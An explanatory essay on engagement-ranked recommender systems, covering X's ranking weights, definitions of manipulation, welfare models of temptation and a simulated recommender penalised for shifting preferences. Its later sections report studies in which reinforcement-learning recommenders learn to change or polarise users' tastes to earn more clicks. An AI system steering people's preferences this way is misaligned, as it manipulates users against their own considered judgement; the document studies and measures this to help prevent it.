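# Engagement without manipulation in recommender systems and what it costs

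## Engagement, user welfare and manipulation

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a user sees, such as posts in a social feed, the next video on YouTube or products in an online shop. Most large social platforms order items mainly by predicted engagement, meaning the actions users take on items, such as clicks, likes, comments and watch time. Ranking this way may make the software better at finding what people like. It may also change what they like, or keep them watching things they would rather have skipped, and researchers discuss these last two possibilities as manipulation. Whether a platform can avoid them without losing engagement is partly an empirical question, but much also depends on how one defines the terms and what one compares the platform with.

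### How ranking works

X publishes much of the code behind its "For You" feed, which makes it a convenient specimen. As X (2026) describes the process in its documentation, the software first gathers candidate posts from two places: recent posts by accounts the user follows, and posts from everybody else that resemble what the user has engaged with before. Filters drop duplicates, old posts, posts from blocked accounts and posts the user has already seen. A neural network then takes in the user's history of likes, replies and shares and estimates, for every remaining candidate, the probability of fifteen different actions. Most of these are things a platform is glad of, such as a like, a reply, a repost or a pause over the post. A few are complaints: tapping "not interested", muting or blocking the author, reporting the post. The score is a weighted sum,

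score = Σ weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ),

with negative weights on complaints. After some adjustments, one of which stops a single author from filling the feed, the posts with the highest scores appear at the top.

The weights set how much each action counts relative to the others. Twitter (now X) released its formula in March 2023. Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, calculated from it that a like was worth half a repost and a reply was worth 27 reposts (NYU Center for Social Media and Politics, *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*). Suppose three posts compete for the top of one user's feed under those weights (0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 27 for a reply). The probabilities below are invented.

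| Post | P(like) | P(repost) | P(reply) | Score with reply weight 27 | Score with reply weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| A political provocation | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 2.22 | 0.14 |
| An explanation of a new tax rule | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.22 |

The provocation ranks first under the 2023 weights because replies contribute 2.16 (27 × 0.08) of its 2.22 points. Cutting the reply weight to 1 completely reverses the order for the same user and posts. A negative weight can also push the provocation down the ranking. If the user has a 5% chance of tapping "not interested" on it, and the formula subtracts 50 times that chance, its score drops to about −0.28 even with the reply weight still at 27.

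Weights of that size do occur. In August 2026, Kumari reported in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X had released the parameters that weight its signals. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick's unofficial reading of the code, puts the weight on "not interested" at −43.2 in August and −47.52 in late September, compared with about 0.7 for a like.

Platforms set these numbers largely by experiment. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) combines public evidence with what practitioners from seven large platforms were willing to disclose at a workshop. To test a ranking change, a team typically runs the new version on some users for one or two weeks and compares their clicks, impressions (items displayed) and quality scores with those of users on the old version. Many companies also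 keep a randomly chosen "holdout" group on the older version for six to twelve months to measure the combined effect of a team's changes.

Finding the weights that would maximise long-run use is much harder, and the practitioners reported no consensus on how to do it. It would take many large, long experiments, and a full ranking function often has hundreds of terms, so teams explore only a small part of the possible combinations of weights. Ordinary usage data gives more precise estimates, but hidden differences between users bias them. It seems safest to treat any feed's current weights as the result of many short tests, with no guarantee that they maximise anything over years.

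### Engagement, retention and welfare

Retention is whether users keep coming back over weeks or months, which companies usually track as daily or monthly active users. User welfare is how well off people are by their own considered judgement. Someone who watches short videos until two in the morning and regrets it has been highly engaged but is probably worse off. This lowers retention only if the regret eventually drives them away, and it may not, because their friends are on the platform and the habit is strong. Retention can therefore reflect some harms that clicks don't, but it still measures behaviour rather than welfare.

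Businesses have good reasons to track engagement and retention. Each view is an opportunity to show an advertisement. Servers record every user's clicks within seconds at almost no cost, and clicks can change quickly enough to be useful in a two-week test. Companies set top-level goals for daily active users and revenue, then derive individual teams' goals from them.

Server logs don't record users' welfare, so someone has to ask about it, either with an item-level survey (was this post worth your time?) or with a user-level survey about the whole experience, mood or life satisfaction. Cunningham and colleagues point out that surveys have the advantage that a platform can send them to a random sample of users, whereas most clicks come from a small fraction of users, who therefore have a disproportionate influence on what the models learn.

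### How engagement rises

The non-manipulative way to raise engagement is to serve people's existing preferences better. A user who likes woodworking sees more woodworking videos and fewer about football, watches more, and is happy to do so.

A recommender can also raise engagement by changing the user's tastes. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) observe in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, because more content exists for them or because a strong taste produces more clicks than a lukewarm one. Long-horizon optimisation, which counts the total response over many future steps, rewards moving a user towards such a taste, whereas myopic optimisation, which picks items for the next response only, does not. The usual metrics would count a feed as a success even if it completely overwrote somebody's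 preferences, as long as the person went on clicking.

A feed can also exploit users' impulses, bypassing their considered preferences without changing them. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the example of a recommender that nudges people into a long video series, which they then finish because they have already spent hours on it. One account of such behaviour divides the user into a fast, impulsive system and a slower, deliberate one that would have chosen differently.

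The choice of signals matters a lot for this route. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan was relieved that the 2023 formula appeared to leave out dwell time, which is how long people pause on a post. He reasoned that ranking by dwell time amplifies material people cannot help staring at but would never share. The list of predicted actions that X published in 2026 includes dwelling. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2018 that people on Facebook engage more with posts that come closer to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they did not like them.

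An engagement figure does not show which of these routes produced it, and real cases are often ambiguous. The spread of angry posts and clickbait is consistent with recommenders having learned to exploit outrage, but Carroll, Chan and colleagues note that social networks and the supply of such content could explain at least part of it. They also find it ironic that platforms began moving towards long-horizon optimisation partly to get rid of clickbait, because a system that plans over many steps has more room for slow influence that nobody is monitoring. Keeping the ranking model myopic may not prevent this influence, because a company that repeatedly retrains and tunes a short-term model, and keeps whichever version earns most, is itself optimising over the long run.

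### Definitions of manipulation

The most influential definitions of manipulation centre on hidden influence. The philosopher Daniel Susser and colleagues define it as intentional, covert influence on a person's decisions that targets and exploits weaknesses in how the person decides. Covertness remains central in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on language models that defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective the person cannot see. Carroll, Chan and colleagues surveyed the rival definitions and found that they draw on four notions: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. All four are hard to apply when the possible manipulator is software.

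They say an incentive exists when influencing the user would increase the reward a system receives in training. An analyst can look for one by drawing a causal influence diagram, a graph of which variables affect which. If a path runs from the choice of post, through the user's state of mind, to later reward, there is an incentive to influence that state. But a system with this incentive may not have acted on it. The training data may have been too limited for the system to discover the strategy, or the system may have had too little influence on people for the strategy to increase its reward. The analyst also has to choose the variables, and a neural network may not separate a person's preferences from their beliefs as the diagram does.

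Intent would distinguish a system that reliably exploits people from one that did so once by accident while trying things out. Carroll, Chan and colleagues attribute intent to a system if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. One formal version, modelled on criminal law, requires that the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw it, and benefited from it. Checking foresight means inspecting the system's model of the world, which is implicit and hard to access in many learned systems.

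*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) borrows a workaround from the law, which is to impute intent from the designers' aims, the product's purpose, or effects that somebody should have foreseen, as in negligence. This looks more workable for feeds, since the company reads the engagement reports. But it changes the question from what the software did to what the company should have known, and the paper concedes that imputing intent gets harder as systems act more independently of their makers.

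Covertness is hard to establish. People who use a feed generally know that an algorithm chooses the posts and that the company would like them to stay, but they do not know how engineers trained it or why they are seeing a particular post. Carroll, Chan and colleagues doubt that any answer to which of these kinds of ignorance makes the influence covert holds across contexts. Asking users is unreliable because respondents tend to say yes. The engineers may not understand the model's behaviour either.

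Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, object to requiring that manipulation be covert, because a guilt trip can be manipulative even when its victim recognizes it. They would keep covertness only as a useful proxy. Their point applies rather well to feeds. Carroll, Chan and colleagues classify influence that a person notices as persuasion if the person accepts it and coercion if not. Someone who opens an app at midnight, knowing how the next two hours will go and wishing otherwise, fits neither description, because nothing stops them from closing it.

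Deciding whether a recommender has harmed a user requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. If the baseline is the user's starting state, every change counts as harm, even learning the news. If the baseline is how the user would have developed without the recommender, somebody still has to judge which differences are bad, and no neutral judge exists for political opinions. *Manipulation and the AI Act* offers a modest measure of harm, the time a user spends on a platform when they don't want to be there. The harm can be as small as a load of laundry left undone or as large as years lost to scrolling. Other writers avoid the judgement by treating all intentional influence as manipulation, but then a program that orders maths exercises to improve pupils' understanding also counts as manipulative, even though it would be useless if it didn't influence them.

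The most usable definition of manipulation for recommenders seems to be one that depends on the user's own judgment. Under this definition, manipulation is influence that serves the system's objective by changing users, or exploiting their weaknesses, in ways they would not endorse. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that a platform could collect this judgment by asking people how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, or by asking them after a change whether they approve of it. The second question has a weakness, because people may approve of the change as a result of the feed having altered their tastes.

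### Cost compared with what

A figure for how much a restraint changes engagement means little without a baseline. Suppose a platform adopts some restraint on its recommender and engagement settles at 95 on an index where its previous feed scored 100. Engagement has fallen by 5% from the previous feed. An unconstrained long-horizon system might have reached 120, and a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, might have reached 80. The restrained feed's engagement would then be about 21% lower than the long-horizon system's and 19% higher than the chronological feed's.

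The choice of baseline can determine in advance whether a restraint on the ranking could increase engagement. If the baseline is a ranking that already maximises long-run engagement, a restraint can only reduce that engagement or leave it unchanged, because restricting the options can never raise the maximum. But the weights in a present-day feed were set using short tests, so a restraint might happen to move the feed closer to the long-run optimum and increase engagement.

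"No recommender at all" can mean several things. Carroll, Chan and colleagues ask whether it should mean random posts, posts in reverse chronological order, a competitor's recommender, or no platform. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues approximate it with a random recommender. They also consider measuring change from the user's initial preferences, which they call very crude. Real tests that compare chronological and ranked feeds don't isolate the effect of ranking by engagement. Practitioners told Cunningham and colleagues that the chronological feed usually keeps some quality filters, and that the ranked feed includes many terms besides predicted engagement. The tests also measure effects only on viewers, so they miss any change in what people choose to post.

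The length of the test matters about as much. In a Facebook test described in internal documents from 2018, a partly chronological feed reduced time spent by 3% after ten days, and time spent was still falling when the test ended. In experiments in 2020, similar feeds reduced time spent by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. The tests differed in other ways, so duration does not explain the whole gap, but an analyst who stopped at day ten would have reported a small drop. Twitter's long-running chronological group, which began in 2016, had about 38% fewer impressions a day. That figure is not comparable with the others because it measures posts displayed instead of minutes, and a feed of long videos could display fewer posts while increasing time spent.

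### Randomised tests and sample size

Users who choose a chronological feed differ from those who do not, so comparing the two groups reveals little about the feed's effects. In a randomised test, the experimenter assigns people to feeds by chance. With enough people, the groups are alike on average in everything except the feed they get, so the experimenter can attribute a later difference between them to the feed, within the margin of random error.

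To compare effects on different outcomes, researchers divide each effect by the outcome's standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much people vary. If life satisfaction on a ten-point scale has an SD of 2, an intervention that raises the average by 0.1 points has an effect of 0.05 SD, which is small for any one person. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically affect broad outcomes such as well-being and polarisation by less than 0.05 SD after one to six months.

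Effects of this size need large samples. With n people in each of two groups, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of √(2/n) SD. Experimenters conventionally want at most a 5% risk of a false alarm and at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. To meet both requirements, the true effect, d, must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the first plus 0.84 for the second). Setting d = 2.8 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives roughly 16/d² people per group, which is 6,400 for an effect of 0.05 SD and about 17,800 for an effect of 0.03 SD. A study with 1,000 people per group can reliably detect only effects of about 0.13 SD or more.

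If only half of the treated group complies with the treatment, the average effect halves and the required sample quadruples. Surveying participants beforehand lets researchers adjust for their earlier answers, which cuts the required sample roughly in half if earlier and later answers correlate at 0.7.

Small changes in engagement are easier to measure than small changes in welfare, which makes engagement the easier guide for a platform to use. If the standard deviation of daily minutes across users is about equal to the mean, a 1% change is 0.01 SD, and detecting it takes 160,000 users per group. A large platform can easily assign that many and already has the data on its servers, whereas a welfare study of the same precision would need 320,000 people to answer a questionnaire. A company can therefore detect a 1% loss of viewing time in a test that misses a small loss of well-being. A null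 result on well-being also doesn't rule out effects on society as a whole, because publishers adapt to the ranking, and an experiment that compares individual users on one platform does not measure the effects of that adaptation.

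## A model in which more engagement can mean less welfare

Engagement rises when a feed serves people's tastes better, but also when it plays on their impulses. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a mathematical model in which a platform can do either without knowing which. The model leaves out advertising revenue, and the platform aims only to make its users happy. Its one mistake is to treat behaviour as revealed preference, assuming that people want whatever they keep consuming.

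The paper compares the platform to a party host who finds an empty bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest who emptied it may have loved the chips, or may be hoping someone will take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been good for the guest.

### How a session unfolds

The model divides a user into an impulsive "system 1", which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a reflective "system 2", which thinks ahead and decides whether to open the app. The labels come from psychology, but here they stand loosely for the two sides of any conflict between what people do in the moment and what they would choose on reflection. The model treats system 2's preferences as the user's real ones, so "utility" here means utility to system 2.

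The user sees one item after another, and four numbers describe the situation:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time one item takes.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more. The paper calls this the content's span.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, in which case the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. The paper calls this moreishness.

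System 2 has had enough after any given item with probability 1−q, so the part of the session it wants lasts 1/(1−q) items on average. Each of those items is worth v−W more than the alternative. After that, the user can leave only when system 1 loses interest. With probability p the user consumes at least one extra item, with probability p² at least two, and so on, so the overrun averages p + p² + p³ + … = p/(1−p) items. These have no value to system 2, and each costs W in lost time. Adding the two parts together gives the paper's formulas:

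session length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

utility = (v−W)/(1−q) − W × p/(1−p)

Engagement in this model is session length, counted in items. System 2 is assumed to know roughly what a visit is worth, including the overrun. If the second formula gives a negative number, the user stays away, and both length and utility are zero.

The table works through some cases with v = 2 and W = 1.

| p | q | Wanted items | Overrun | Session length | Utility |
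|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 5 | 9 | 0 (a visit would last 14) | 0 (a visit would give −4) |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 makes sessions 50% longer but cuts utility from 4 to 1. In a two-week test, the longer sessions would look like a clear success. Raising q to 0.9 instead makes sessions even longer and more than doubles utility. A platform that measures only session length cannot distinguish between the two rows with an average session of nine items, even though utility is 1 in one row and 7 in the other.

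If p is the only thing the platform can change, maximising engagement takes the user to the point where visiting is worth nothing, because as long as utility is positive, a slightly higher p means a slightly longer session. In the example this point is p = 5/6, where sessions average ten items and utility is zero. If p rises any further, the user quits. The platform would see engagement climb steadily and then collapse. The paper compares this to going cold turkey, and remarks that the people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users.

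With the same numbers, a feed with no moreishness halves the session from ten items to five, compared with the feed that maximises engagement, and raises utility from 0 to 5. The loss of engagement can therefore be large even when every lost item was unwanted. The parameters are invented, though, so the 50% is not an estimate for any real platform.

### The content manifold

A platform controls p, q and v only indirectly, through choices like topic, format and length. Each choice brings some combination of the three. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of available combinations a content manifold. Whether higher engagement is good for users depends on the shape of this set.

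Engagement and utility rise together if better content raises q and v and leaves p at zero, but they move in opposite directions if only p can change. Funny or exciting content probably raises both p and v, since it is harder to put down and also more enjoyable. Suppose v = 2 + p, with q still at 0.8 and W at 1. As p goes from 0 to about 0.55, sessions lengthen from 5 items to 6.2 and utility rises from 5 to 6.5. By p = 0.8, sessions have reached 9 items, but utility is back at 5. Utility falls to zero at p ≈ 0.9, with sessions of about 14.5 items. A platform that checked user satisfaction only after the first few increases in p would miss the later decline.

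The paper proves that when the most engaging content isn't the best for users, it must be either more moreish, or both longer in span and lower in value per item. The second case doesn't require any impulsiveness. With p = 0, a user watches five videos from a concise instructional series (v = 2, q = 0.8) and gets utility of 5, but watches ten from a padded series (v = 1.3, q = 0.9) and gets utility of only 3. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) also treats engagement and utility as separate quantities for a user who always picks the most useful item on offer, so temptation isn't a factor there either.

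Engagement is a reasonable target when no available content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. The paper bounds the damage in this case. If p never exceeds a, and v always stays within b of some typical value v₀, then maximising engagement costs the user at most

2b × (session length at the user's optimum) + a(v₀ + b)/(1−a).

With a = 0.1, b = 0.1, v₀ = 2 and an ideal session of six items, the bound is about 1.4, or roughly a quarter of the utility available when W = 1. This is a fairly weak guarantee for content that is already quite uniform, and it gets weaker as sessions get longer.

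The paper treats the manifold as fixed. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) instead lets creators adapt what they produce to the metric the platform rewards. A platform could then start with salad-like content, find that engagement works well as a target, and gradually fill with chip-like content.

### Autoplay and breaks

Kleinberg and colleagues show that if a feed draws each item at random from several sources, its p, q and v are the weighted averages of the sources' values. They use this to analyse reminders to take a break. They treat a reminder as an item with low moreishness, low value and high span, because looking at it doesn't satisfy the wish for more videos.

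For example, suppose breaks fill one slot in ten, have no value, never trigger system 1 and don't change system 2's appetite. For moreish content, with p = 0.8, q = 0.8 and v = 2, they shorten the session from 9 slots to 8.1 and raise utility from 1 to about 1.9. For less moreish content, with p = 0.5, they lower utility from 4 to 3.6, because the user had little overrun to begin with and now has to sit through interruptions.

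A break can work this way only if it returns control to system 2. *Can't Stop* (2026), an experiment on infinite scrolling in short-video apps, compared an explicit pop-up with two gradual interventions. Participants with low self-control and high impulsivity benefited from the pop-up but not from either gradual design. This fits the model quite well, since a gradual change may never interrupt the user. It also suggests that p varies a lot between people, so an average across all users could hide the effect on those with the most to gain.

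Autoplay has the opposite effect, raising p by removing a moment at which the user might stop. A platform can use the effects of these features to infer which content is moreish. If turning on autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. Moreishness is also suggested if many users leave straight after a break, or if more users choose to add breaks as the platform optimises for engagement. These inferences depend on the designer being right about what the feature does, which behavioural data alone cannot establish.

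With autoplay off, the user chooses from a menu, so the model changes slightly. A longer menu is more likely to contain something system 2 values, but also something that catches system 1's eye first. If each thumbnail has a 0.1 probability of catching system 1's eye first, the chance that at least one does is 41% with five thumbnails and 65% with ten. Choosing the menu length that maximises engagement tends to produce too many options. In one counterexample, however, the user gets more utility and consumes less with the longer menu, because fear of getting sucked in makes system 2 pickier about staying.

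### What a little extra data can do

Surveys are too scarce to train a ranking model on their own, but based on the model in this section, a platform may need only a few answers to learn what kind of content it has. Suppose users say they would like to watch five videos per visit, and the logs record nine. The gap of four equals p/(1−p), so p is 0.8. But minimising this gap would be a mistake. A user who never visits has no gap, and in the example of funny content, where value rises with moreishness, the best feed for the user still has a gap of about 1.2 items.

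A platform could also ask people how satisfied they were after a session and check whether satisfaction rises with session length. Expected utility eventually falls as sessions get longer if p is greater than q, because the longest sessions are mostly overrun, and eventually rises if q is greater than p. But when p = q and v is twice W, as in the second row of the table, expected utility is 1 whether the session lasted two items or forty. The platform would then have to compare average satisfaction between two versions of the feed to notice a problem.

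Counting users also helps, because people differ in what else they could be doing. In one of the paper's examples, W varies evenly between 0.5 and 1 across users, q is 0.5 and v = 1 + 0.7p. Working through the formulas gives the following results.

| p | Items per visit | Share of users who visit | Items per user, including those who stay away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 100% | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 80% | 2.4 |
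| 0.7 | 4.3 | 38% | 1.6 |

A team with a target for session length would choose the last row. Cutting p from 0.7 to 0.5 shortens visits by about 31% but increases total consumption by almost half, so restraint does not reduce overall engagement relative to this baseline. The sudden collapse comes from modelling a single user. In a varied population, people leave gradually, so a platform that tracks active users gets some warning. Methods that infer value from return visits rely on a similar idea.

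### How well the assumptions hold up

Both the warning and the collapse depend on users foreseeing their own lapses. Someone who thinks only about the wanted part of the session expects a utility of 5 at p = 0.9, gets −4, and comes back tomorrow expecting 5 again, so retention would look excellent. *Auctioning Attention on Social Networks* (Lee and Sundaram, 2026) models users who keep scrolling as long as their interest in the current post is at least β times the cost of viewing the next one, where a perfectly rational user has β = 1. The cost grows with the square of how far down the feed they are, so for equally interesting posts a user with β = 1/4 scrolls about twice as deep as a rational one. Users in this model log in with a fixed probability, so regret about past overconsumption never makes them less likely to return.

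Real people are presumably somewhere between these two. *SwitchTube* (2026) cites a study in which people reported failing to resist media use 76% of the time, more often than any other temptation. It also describes "commitment interfaces", which hold users to a limit they set in advance. People who install one evidently foresee some of their lapses, but their behavior is little evidence about everyone else. Foresight doesn't help when a friend sends a link from another app, because the user arrives without having decided to visit. Kleinberg and colleagues treat such embedded media as skipping system 2's initial decision.

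The assumption that items are independent is also doubtful. In a user study, *WatchLens* (2026) used a pool of 1,000 popular short videos and changed only the policy for recommending the next video on the watch page. Recommending similar videos lengthened sessions on all four measures, with the largest relative change in total watch time. All four measured behaviour, so the similar videos may have been more satisfying or just harder to stop watching.

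In the model too, clustering increases the overrun. If a feed randomly mixes equal amounts of content with p = 0.5 and p = 0.8, the average p is 0.65 and the overrun is about 1.9 items. If half of all sessions contain only one kind and half contain only the other, the overrun averages 2.5 items. The assumption of independence may therefore understate the harm from feeds that keep serving similar content.

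The results also hold when value declines gradually instead of vanishing all at once. In a version in the paper's appendix, each item is worth a constant fraction of the one before, and session length rises with p except for small drops where system 2 decides to stop one item earlier. Neither version includes habit formation, and the paper distinguishes moreishness from addiction, in which past consumption changes what people get from consuming or abstaining later. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) does include an effect of past consumption. Interest depletes with extended consumption, so a well-timed break can increase long-run engagement.

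Identifying welfare with system 2 is partly a philosophical choice. *Recommended Selves* (2026) defends a similar view using Harry Frankfurt's idea of second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. Frankfurt's unwilling addict takes the drug while wishing not to want it, but his record of consumption looks the same as a willing user's. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) adds that clicks and views disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions, especially when the number of clicks and views is very large.

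But there may not be two systems. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) adopts an account in which self-control results from a single calculation, made in the moment, that weighs expected reward, effort and what the person is giving up. On this view, p depends on the person's situation as well as the video, so the same video could be irresistible on a dull evening and easy to close ten minutes before a train. The platform would still face the basic problem, because people can also regret the outcome of a single calculation, but sorting videos into chips and salad would work less well.

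The model also values the overrun at zero, which is rather severe. A reflective plan to watch five videos may be too strict, and the sixth may be pleasant. If each extra item were worth 0.5 in the second row of the table, utility would be 3 instead of 1. Increasing moreishness would still make the user worse off as long as the extra items were worth less than W, but the user would tolerate much more of it before quitting.

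### Later models of temptation

*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) models what people choose and what a recommender should therefore offer them, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues study how long people stay. Each item has an enrichment, the value users truly want, and a temptation, its immediate appeal. Users pick the option with the highest weighted average of the two, and the options always include something off the platform. When users rate an item afterwards, they give enrichment more weight than they did when choosing, which lets a platform estimate the two separately.

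The numbers below are invented, for a user who gives enrichment a weight of 0.25.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.50 |
| Popular science video | 5 | 4 | 4.25 |
| Celebrity gossip | 1 | 6 | 4.75 |
| Online gambling (off the platform) | 0 | 5 | 3.75 |

If the platform recommends only the documentary, the user goes gambling. If it recommends the science video, the user watches it and gains 5. Adding the gossip to the list reduces the gain to 1. An extra recommendation can do unlimited damage in this model, whereas in a standard model it is harmless because the user can ignore it. If the platform has full knowledge of users and items, its best policy is provably to recommend in each round the item with the highest expected enrichment, counting what the user gets from the outside option if they reject it.

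They tested the policy in simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items. It provided more enrichment than ranking by clicks, ratings, pure temptation or pure enrichment, even when it had to estimate everything from past choices and ratings. When the alternatives off the platform were worse than the platform's own items, ranking by clicks beat ranking by enrichment because it kept people from leaving. When the alternatives were better, the usual rankings did harm by keeping people on the platform. A further test used film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, but it is weak evidence about real viewers because they had to simulate the clicks and generated the users' choices from their own model. All of these tests measure enrichment, not viewing time. Engagement could fall a lot under this policy, since the best recommendation for a student with an exam tomorrow is something dull enough that they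 go back to studying.

*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) takes abstention further in a simulation of trips around a city. Under one rule, the recommender suggests an outing only if it is sufficiently likely to be worth the travel. Another rule requires the expected regret, relative to the best outing available, to be small. Otherwise the recommender can make no suggestion and let people choose for themselves.

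Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, instead makes users responsible for steering the algorithm. System 2 decides whether to open each item, system 1 decides how long to stay with it, and the algorithm learns from these choices to maximise engagement. Suppose a tempting item holds someone for ten minutes and a more rewarding one for four. For the rewarding item to produce more engagement on average, the user has to open the tempting one less than 40% of the time, giving up whatever small reward it offers. Shirali proves that this is worthwhile only for users who plan beyond a critical horizon, which can be long. Those users steer the algorithm towards their real interests, while everyone else is steered towards the algorithm's objective.

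A signal that takes the user a little effort, even an extra click on a button that only registers disinterest, shortens the required horizon considerably, because the algorithm can then learn what system 2 thinks without the user having to refuse the content.

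## A simulated recommender penalised for shifting preferences

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a feed can tempt people but cannot change what they like. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues simulated users whose tastes do change with what they see, and tried to stop a recommender from exploiting this. They trained one system to maximise engagement over many steps, and penalised another for moving users away from the preferences they might otherwise have had. The penalised system got about 30% less engagement than the unpenalised one, but only 7.5% less than a myopic system, which is closer to what platforms have traditionally run.

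### Why planning ahead rewards changing users

Suppose a user clicks on 40% of cookery videos and 10% of conspiracy videos, and each conspiracy video they see raises the second figure by two percentage points until it reaches 60%. (The numbers are invented.) A myopic system shows cookery because its click rate is higher now. A long-horizon system can accept fewer clicks at first to get more later. The first 25 conspiracy videos bring 8.5 clicks, compared with 10 for cookery, but each later one brings 0.6 clicks instead of 0.4. By the 33rd video, the conspiracy videos have brought more clicks in total than cookery would have, and over 100 videos they bring 53.5 compared with 40.

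The system doesn't need any concept of a preference to find this strategy. Platforms usually train long-horizon recommenders by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and adjusts towards those that bring the most total reward. The system only has to learn that some sequences of videos lead to more clicks.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) reuses an early demonstration that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built in 2020. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who click on an article return more often, and all users grow more interested in the topics they see. A population of recommenders learns from the clicks, and every so often the experimenters replace the worst performers with copies of the best. This favours recommenders whose users happen to have become easy to please. Over time the recommenders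 attract predictable users and make their tastes even more predictable.

Evans and Kasirzadeh followed in 2021 with a political example. According to the summary in Sparr's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), a simple reinforcement learner learned to tamper with users' preferences by polarising them. The simulated users became more extreme after seeing opposing views, an effect that Bail and colleagues had reported among social media users in 2018. The result depends on that effect. If opposing views had made users more moderate, the same learner would presumably have found a different strategy, or none. Sparr's own thesis deliberately rewards a recommender for shifting political beliefs, and he notes that it doesn't prove that anyone is doing this now.

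### Estimating preferences from choices

A platform that wants to penalise changes in preference first has to measure preferences, and its logs contain only what it displayed and what people chose. Carroll and colleagues represent a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, uₜ, and an item as a list of the same length, xₜ. The engagement value of the item is the product uₜ · xₜ, which is high when the two lists match. They then assume a rule that connects preferences to choices:

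P(user picks x) ∝ (share of x in the feed) × exp(β × uₜ · x)

The number β describes how reliably the user picks the better match. If two equally common items are worth 1 and 0.5 to the user, they pick the better one about 62% of the time when β = 1 and about 88% of the time when β = 4.

A neural network takes the history of feeds and choices as input and produces a probability distribution over the user's current preferences. The choice rule turns this distribution into a prediction of the next choice, and training corrects the network when the prediction is wrong. The network is never given the user's actual preferences, but because the choice rule is fixed, it has to estimate them well to predict choices well.

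Carroll and colleagues forecast the effect of a new recommender by letting it select a feed, drawing a simulated choice from the model, adding both to the history, and repeating. They also train a version that uses a user's later behaviour to estimate what they liked at the start, and then simulates the whole period again under a different recommender. A platform would need this because earlier recommenders have already influenced the people in its logs, and a forecast starting from today would miss those changes.

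In tests, the predictions of users' next preferences were nearly as accurate as an exact calculation that used the true rules of preference change. The replayed histories were somewhat less accurate. They depend on an estimate of the user's starting point, and they have to cover a recommender that was not in the network's training data.

### The penalty

Carroll and colleagues list preference changes that they are willing to trust, which they call safe shifts, and penalise departures from them, rather than trying to define a bad change. One safe shift is no change from the user's initial preferences. The other is the way preferences would have evolved under random recommendations, which they call the natural preference shift. Ideally, "natural" would describe a user who could consider all available content and had full control over how their tastes developed. Nobody can collect data on such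 a person, so the researchers use random recommendations as a substitute.

They measure the distance between the actual and the safe preferences through the items the user chose:

D = Σₜ E[uₜ · xₜ − uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ · xₜ]

For each item, this distance takes the value to the user now and subtracts the value the item would have had under the safe preferences. The simulation represents tastes as directions on a circle, and an item's value is the cosine of the angle between it and the user's taste. For example, a user who started at 130° might now prefer 200° and pick an item at 200°. The item is worth 1 to the user now but would have been worth only 0.34 at the start, so it adds 0.66 to the distance from the initial preferences. If the user's tastes had stayed at 130°, no choice would add anything.

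The system maximises engagement minus ν₁ times the distance from initial preferences and ν₂ times the distance from natural ones. Multiplying this out gives

The penalised objective is a weighted sum of engagement valued by current preferences (weight 1 − ν₁ − ν₂), initial preferences (weight ν₁) and natural preferences (weight ν₂).

The experiments weight the three terms equally, so the system is rewarded equally for satisfying the preferences a user had when they first opened the app, the preferences they have now, and the preferences they would have developed with a random feed. This is a heavy penalty. A lighter one would probably reduce engagement less and let preferences shift more, but Carroll and colleagues report results for only one set of weights.

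### The simulated users

All users start with tastes near 130°, and the catalogue covers the circle evenly. Users choose more consistently when their tastes are near 80° or 270°. The consistency parameter β has a peak of 1 at 80° and a peak of 4 at 270°, so a recommender can earn the most engagement from users whose tastes have reached 270°.

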